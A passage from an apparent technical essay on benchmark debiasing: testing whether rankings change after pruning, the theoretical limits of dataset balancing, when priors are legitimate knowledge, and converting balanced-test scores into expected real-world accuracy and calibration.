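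The method also guarantees part of this stability. Deleting a question that all seven panel members got right takes one correct answer from each of them, so it cannot change their order. Such questions made up 64% of ARC. AFLite can change the order because it removes questions that are easy for one model, including some that other models got wrong.

### Testing whether a change of order is real

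Since a rank correlation can't exceed 1, chance differences between two tests can only pull it down from a perfect match. A value below 1 is therefore not enough to show that debiasing changed the order. The random-removal control already used for pruning gives a fairer standard when the builder applies it to the ranking:

1. Delete as many questions at random as the debiasing removed, taking the same number from each question type.
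2. Score the same models on what remains and calculate the rank correlation with the full test.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or so.
4. Count how often the random sets agree with the full test as little as the debiased set does, or less.

If that happens in 1% of the draws, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Matching the question types matters because a change in the mix of skills can also reorder models. Li's difficulty-matched sets also control for difficulty. A harder test can reorder models because more of them score near chance, and a random subset of the original questions is too easy to show this.

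To check whether debiasing reverses the order of two particular models, the builder can use a bootstrap. The builder draws questions from the original test with replacement until there are as many as before, debiases this new sample, and compares the two models' scores on the sample before and after debiasing. Questions about the same image or text should be drawn together. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the score differences forms an interval for each version. A reversal is well supported if one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below it. If only one interval excludes zero, the models may be equally good on the other version.

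A paired test is simpler for a single version. McNemar's test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose that on 1,000 balanced questions, A alone is right on 150 and B alone on 100. If the models were equally good, each of those 250 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. With 100 questions and a split of 15 to 10, the figure is 42%, although A's lead is five points in both cases. Namjoo and colleagues used this test to compare classifiers trained on the full and pruned TruthfulQA. On their 131 pairs with reversed clues, one classifier's gain of 4.6 points amounted to six pairs and had a 29% probability of arising by chance.

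With 14 models and 91 pairs to test, the builder should also choose the important comparisons in advance or correct for their number.

### What a preserved or changed order can prove

A preserved order is weak evidence that the debiased test still measures the same thing as the original, because removing items at random also preserves most of the order while leaving every shortcut in place. It doesn't show that the original test was sound either. In the worked example, B and C keep their order although much of each model's original score came from guessing the usual answer. But if the order is preserved, anyone who only wants to rank those models can use the smaller test.

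A change in the ranking is just as ambiguous. It may mean that some models had been guessing. But Learned-Mixin's rise on VQA-CP did not reflect better use of the picture, and a model can fall on a filtered set simply because it resembles the model used for filtering. Namjoo and colleagues count the high correlation in favour of TruthfulQA-476, while noting that the ranking need not stay exactly the same, since some models may exploit the clues better than others. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that hardly any correlation could count against the pruning, so a high one is only weak evidence for it.

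Agreement with an outside measure is more informative if that measure concerns the same ability. Chatbot Arena reflects what people like in conversation, so it is a loose standard for a test of school science. A better check is to compare models with a known difference, as Kervadec and colleagues did with a model trained on smoothed answers and a copy trained on skewed ones. Other test builders could train one copy of a model to use the shortcut they removed, then check that their new test ranks that copy lower.

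## How far balancing can go in principle

Every repair described so far can leave some shortcuts in place, because the builder has to choose which groups to balance or which probe to use. Some language researchers argue that no single word should help a model predict the answer. Others reply that balancing can never remove every shortcut, and that it also removes some knowledge a competent reader needs.

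### No single word should predict the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for the strict standard. They call a task a *competency problem* if, for every simple feature x_i of the input and every answer y,

p(y | x_i) = 1 / (number of possible answers)

In most of their analysis, a feature is the presence of one word. If reviews are either positive or negative, half of those containing "amazing" must be positive, and the same must hold for "the", "not" and every other word. They require this because context can reverse what any word contributes, as in "not amazing" or a sarcastic "amazing". They accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for a program that only has to sort real film reviews, but consider it misleading in a test of whether a program understands how people express opinions.

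Ordinary data collection breaks this condition. Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator as someone who draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply but rejects some of them. When "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the annotator discards it with probability r and draws again. Of 100 drawn reviews with the word, the annotator keeps all 50 positive ones and 50(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the positive share becomes

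50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

A rejection rate of 20% gives an expected share of 56%, and a rate of 50% gives 67%. The model describes the result of many habits, though nobody claims that annotators work this way. Collecting more data from the same people does not help, because the expected share stays the same and the skew becomes easier to detect. Adding annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if they all picked up the same habit from the instructions.

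To find skewed words, the researchers use a z-test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a particular label, and p₀ is the share under perfect balance. SNLI, the inference dataset, has three labels, so p₀ is one third. It has 28,000 different words, some of which would look skewed by chance, so the researchers divided their 1% significance level by 28,000. As a result, z must reach about 5 for a word to count as skewed. A word that occurs 100 times reaches that threshold if one label covers about 57% of its uses, while a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches it at about 36%.

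A very large number of SNLI's words fail this test. The words "for" and "to" show the strongest evidence of skew towards the neutral label, which fits the annotators' habit of adding a purpose to make a sentence neutral. A high z-score is strong evidence that a word is skewed, but the skew can still be small. A guesser gains little from a word whose most common label covers 36% of its uses instead of 33%, unless it can combine many such clues. When the researchers gave single words without context to a model trained on SNLI, it leaned towards the labels indicated by the words' z-scores, by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. They caution that one-word inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

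The analysis also applies to edited examples, such as those in contrast sets. If editors reverse every label, they also reverse the skew of any word they leave in place, as with the horror reviews described earlier. Reversing half of the labels instead splits the edited reviews containing that word evenly between the labels. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend edits that change the label about half the time. This advice is for edited examples used on their own, because a test that pairs each original with a label-reversing edit already balances any word the editors left in place.

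### Balancing pairs of words as well

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, start from the same premise, that any word can mislead, and apply it to combinations of words. One of their examples is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model can still learn the set by memorising the four word pairs. That model would label "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" on its own. Removing this shortcut requires balancing pairs of words too, and the same argument then applies to groups of three.

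They use the XOR function to show where this ends. XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Answer in the copy added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four rows, neither input predicts the answer on its own, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means repeating every row with the opposite answer, which leaves a model nothing to learn. The same happens with text if a builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level removes every shortcut while keeping enough to learn from. They concede that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise.

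### What carries over to test sets

Their argument concerns training data. A test set needs correct answers, but a model doesn't have to be able to learn the task from it. The four original XOR rows make a good test for a model that learned the function elsewhere, since such a model scores 100% and guessing from only one input scores 50%.

Balancing the pairs would spoil this test in a different way, by making half the answers wrong. The same limit applies to any test where each question has one correct answer. Builders can balance the answers for any part of the input that does not determine the answer, such as the question without the picture, but balancing them for the complete input would require false labels.

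The four-phrase example does apply to test sets. A test can be balanced for every word and still reward memorised word pairs, much as both partial-input baselines would fail to detect the code words that Feng and colleagues hid in premises and hypotheses. But a test builder who suspects one pair can add counterexamples such as "not very good" without worrying whether the set remains learnable. If a test comes with its own training set, as GQA does, the original argument still applies to the training questions.

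Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building larger test sets instead of large training sets, to gain statistical power. Later, in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) trained models mostly on examples that fit the shortcuts and tested them on examples that didn't. Removing the counterexamples from training lowered test scores by 15.8 points on average when a partial-input model had identified them, and by 31.8 when a clustering method had. This setup is a changed-prior test, so it may share the weakness of VQA-CP, where models could gain by avoiding the usual answer.

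### Which correlations are spurious

Under the strict standard, "pizza" and "amazing" are alike if both tend to occur in positive reviews. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to distinguish them. Each sentence names a food, continues with a phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective, as in "The pizza isn't disappointing." The food predicts the opinion if reviewers like pizza more than sushi, but the phrase and the adjective can predict it even if nobody has a favourite food.

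Suppose half the sentences are positive, and 10% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones use negation. Then "isn't" gives no information about the opinion, but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. To balance "delicious" without changing the positive sentences, 90% of the negative ones would have to contain "isn't delicious". But then 90% of the sentences with "isn't" would be negative. Both words are uninformative only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use negation. A realistic grammar would add many more such conditions, so natural text will almost never meet the strict standard.

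Eisenstein proposes asking whether replacing a word changes the answer. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. Only correlations like the one between "pizza" and praise are artifacts worth removing. Word counts cannot identify them, because "pizza" and "delicious" might predict praise equally well. In the perfectly balanced case, "delicious" predicts nothing, yet it still affects the meaning. Calling a correlation spurious therefore requires an assumption about which parts of the input can change the answer, which has to come from knowledge of the task.

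Builders can turn such assumptions into tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the director's name in a film review. A sensitivity test makes a change that should reverse the answer, as most edits in contrast sets do. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) explains that words that do affect the answer are harder to deal with. To check whether a model relies too much on "not", a builder has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence, which can cause other problems.

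Joshi and colleagues show how large this effect can be by comparing two sets of counterexamples to the same shortcut, the assumption that a hypothesis follows from a premise if it uses the same words. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of the counterexamples from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice. The HANS score alone would make the model look much more dependent on the shortcut than the MultiNLI score does.

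### When a prior is the right answer

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing can be undesirable even where it is possible. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, so listeners fill it in with default assumptions. In 2022, the best answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. In the context of 2019, the answer was Donald Trump, and in the context of the first season of the television series *The West Wing*, it was the fictional Josiah Bartlet. A model without a default could not answer the question when no context was given. Hudson and Manning gave a similar reason for keeping real-world tendencies in GQA.

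Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes. They would often prefer a model to abstain or ask for more information. A RoBERTa model trained to classify film reviews was 99.99% confident that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" was positive, although the sentence could express delight or disappointment.

The disagreement is partly about training and partly about scoring. A balanced test reduces the credit a model gets for using its knowledge to guess, but it doesn't remove that knowledge. Whether this is fair depends on how much evidence the question contains. A model that answers "red" has failed to read the picture if it clearly shows a green apple, but not if the picture is too blurred to show the apple's color.

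Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, study how well people and models estimate an object's size in centimetres from one photograph, which never contains all the evidence needed. They used a tape to measure objects in everyday scenes and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10%. A person looking at the photographs was right on 39.3% of 331 questions. ChatGPT 5.5, which received only the questions, was right on 36.9%, and the best open model, which also received the photographs, was right on 30.8%. Knowing how tall microwaves usually are is a large part of the skill, so success without the photographs doesn't make these questions bad.

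In other cases the evidence is sufficient and models ignore it. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, gave eleven open models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. They fitted the choice between the pictured and the expected answer with

log-odds of the pictured answer = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the prior) + c

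For ten of the models, a and b were both clearly positive, meaning that the model relied more on its expectation when the picture was blurred or the expectation was strong, as a sensible observer would with uncertain evidence. But with the original pictures, the models still gave the expected answer in 18–36% of cases. Clarity and the strength of the expectation together explained only 3–10% of the variation between cases, so most of these errors cannot be explained as a reasonable response to poor pictures.

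On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test of questions with images, an average of 41.95% of the models' errors repeated the answer the model had given without the image. *VMMU* treats these as cases where a model stuck to its prior, but some may be coincidences or questions on which the model used the image and misread it.

### An estimated bias that tracked the right answers

Correcting a model for a prior is risky if the prior can be either knowledge or bias. One common correction divides the probability a model gives each option by the average probability it gives that option across many questions. Zhang tested this correction in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (November 2026), on models that choose answers to questions about pictures.

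On A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, Zhang calculated this average for the 54 answers that had each been an option at least eight times. In four models, it correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often the answer was correct. Dividing by it made the models answer between 2 and 15 fewer of the 1,145 questions correctly. The supposed bias was largely the real frequency of each answer.

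The losses are small, and the correlation doesn't show that the models were guessing. If "umbrella" is often correct and a model usually recognises umbrellas, its average probability for "umbrella" will be high even if it bases every answer on the picture. A model's answer frequencies alone therefore cannot show how much it relies on a prior.

The correction helped by 0.3 to 4.5 points on two image-classification tests that use the same question and options for every picture. One of them asks about land use in satellite images. Its ten answers are roughly equally common, so a model that strongly favours one is probably making mistakes. The correction might do harm on images from a region that is mostly forest. Zhang suggests checking the correlation on labelled examples first and leaving the prior alone if the correlation is above about 0.5, though this threshold is only a rule of thumb.

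Whether removing a language prior helps a model also depends on how the test is built. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that removing the prior helped models on tests with realistic wrong captions and hurt them on tests with unrealistic ones, which the prior could rule out.

### Balanced training, natural text

A model that hasn't learned the real frequencies of word senses can lose accuracy on ordinary text. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, trained models to tell apart the senses of 20 words, such as "bank" and "deck". They trained one version of each model on data with the natural skew and another on data balanced by deleting examples of the common senses until all senses were equally frequent. They tested both versions on text with the natural skew. Balancing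 lowered accuracy by 12.6 and 5.8 points for two simple classifiers, and by 2.1 and 1.1 points for the smaller and larger versions of BERT.

The deletions also left less training data, which could explain losses of this size. When Loureiro and colleagues cut the data to a quarter without changing the sense frequencies, the larger BERT lost 1.2 points. But that cut also made the model worse at the rarest senses, whereas balancing made it choose them more often. After balancing, its recall on the rarest senses rose by 5.2 points on average, but its precision on them fell by 7.8 points. Its recall on the most common senses fell by 2.4 points.

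A balanced test would rank these two versions in the opposite order. On natural text, the version with balanced training scored 1.1 points lower than the other. If the most common and rarest senses counted equally, it would score 1.4 points higher, the average of +5.2 and −2.4.

### From a balanced score to real frequencies

A balanced score alone does not tell a user how often a model will be right in practice. That depends on how common each answer is:

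expected accuracy = Σ π(a) × acc(a)

Here π(a) is how common answer a is where the model will be used, and acc(a) is the model's accuracy on questions with that answer. The earlier apple model, with 95% accuracy on red, 60% on green and 20% on yellow, scored 86% on the original mix and 58% when the colours counted equally. In an orchard with 80% green apples and 10% of each other colour, the model would be right 59.5% of the time.

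The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a test asks whether a photograph of a pipe shows a crack, with 500 cracked and 500 sound pipes, and three models all score 90%. In use, only one pipe in 100 is cracked. The right-hand columns show what to expect from 10,000 pipes:

| Model | Cracked pipes right | Sound pipes right | Cracks found | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Accuracy in use |
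|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90.0% |
| B | 81% | 99% | 81 | 99 | 45% | 98.8% |
| C | 99% | 81% | 99 | 1,881 | 5% | 81.2% |

With π for the share of cracked pipes, s for the share of cracks the model finds and f for the share of sound pipes it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

B and C have identical balanced scores, but an inspector with little time would prefer B, while C might be better if a missed crack could be fatal. Ordinary accuracy is no better a guide, because a model that never reports a crack would be right 99% of the time.

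A model's confidence also has to change with the frequencies. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a model is calibrated on the balanced test, where half the pipes are cracked, and it is 90% sure of a crack. The odds of a crack are then 9 to 1. In use, only 1 pipe in 100 is cracked, so the odds before looking are 1 to 99. The same evidence changes them to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. Conversely, a model calibrated for everyday use will give cracks far too low a probability on the balanced test.

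A user who knows the real frequencies can make these conversions if the builder publishes the accuracy for each answer separately. But a balanced test may estimate the false-alarm rate poorly. Model B wrongly flagged 5 of the 500 sound pipes, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3% for its false-alarm rate. The share of its alarms that are real could therefore be from about 26% to 66%, even if we knew exactly how many cracks it finds. If the builder balanced the test by discarding thousands of photographs of sound pipes, keeping them would have narrowed this range.

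The conversions also assume that the cracked and sound pipes in the test are typical of those in use. Matched pairs and pruning often break this assumption. If the builder chose sound pipes with scratches that look like cracks, the test will overstate the model's false alarm rate on ordinary pipes, and adjusting for how common cracks are cannot correct that.
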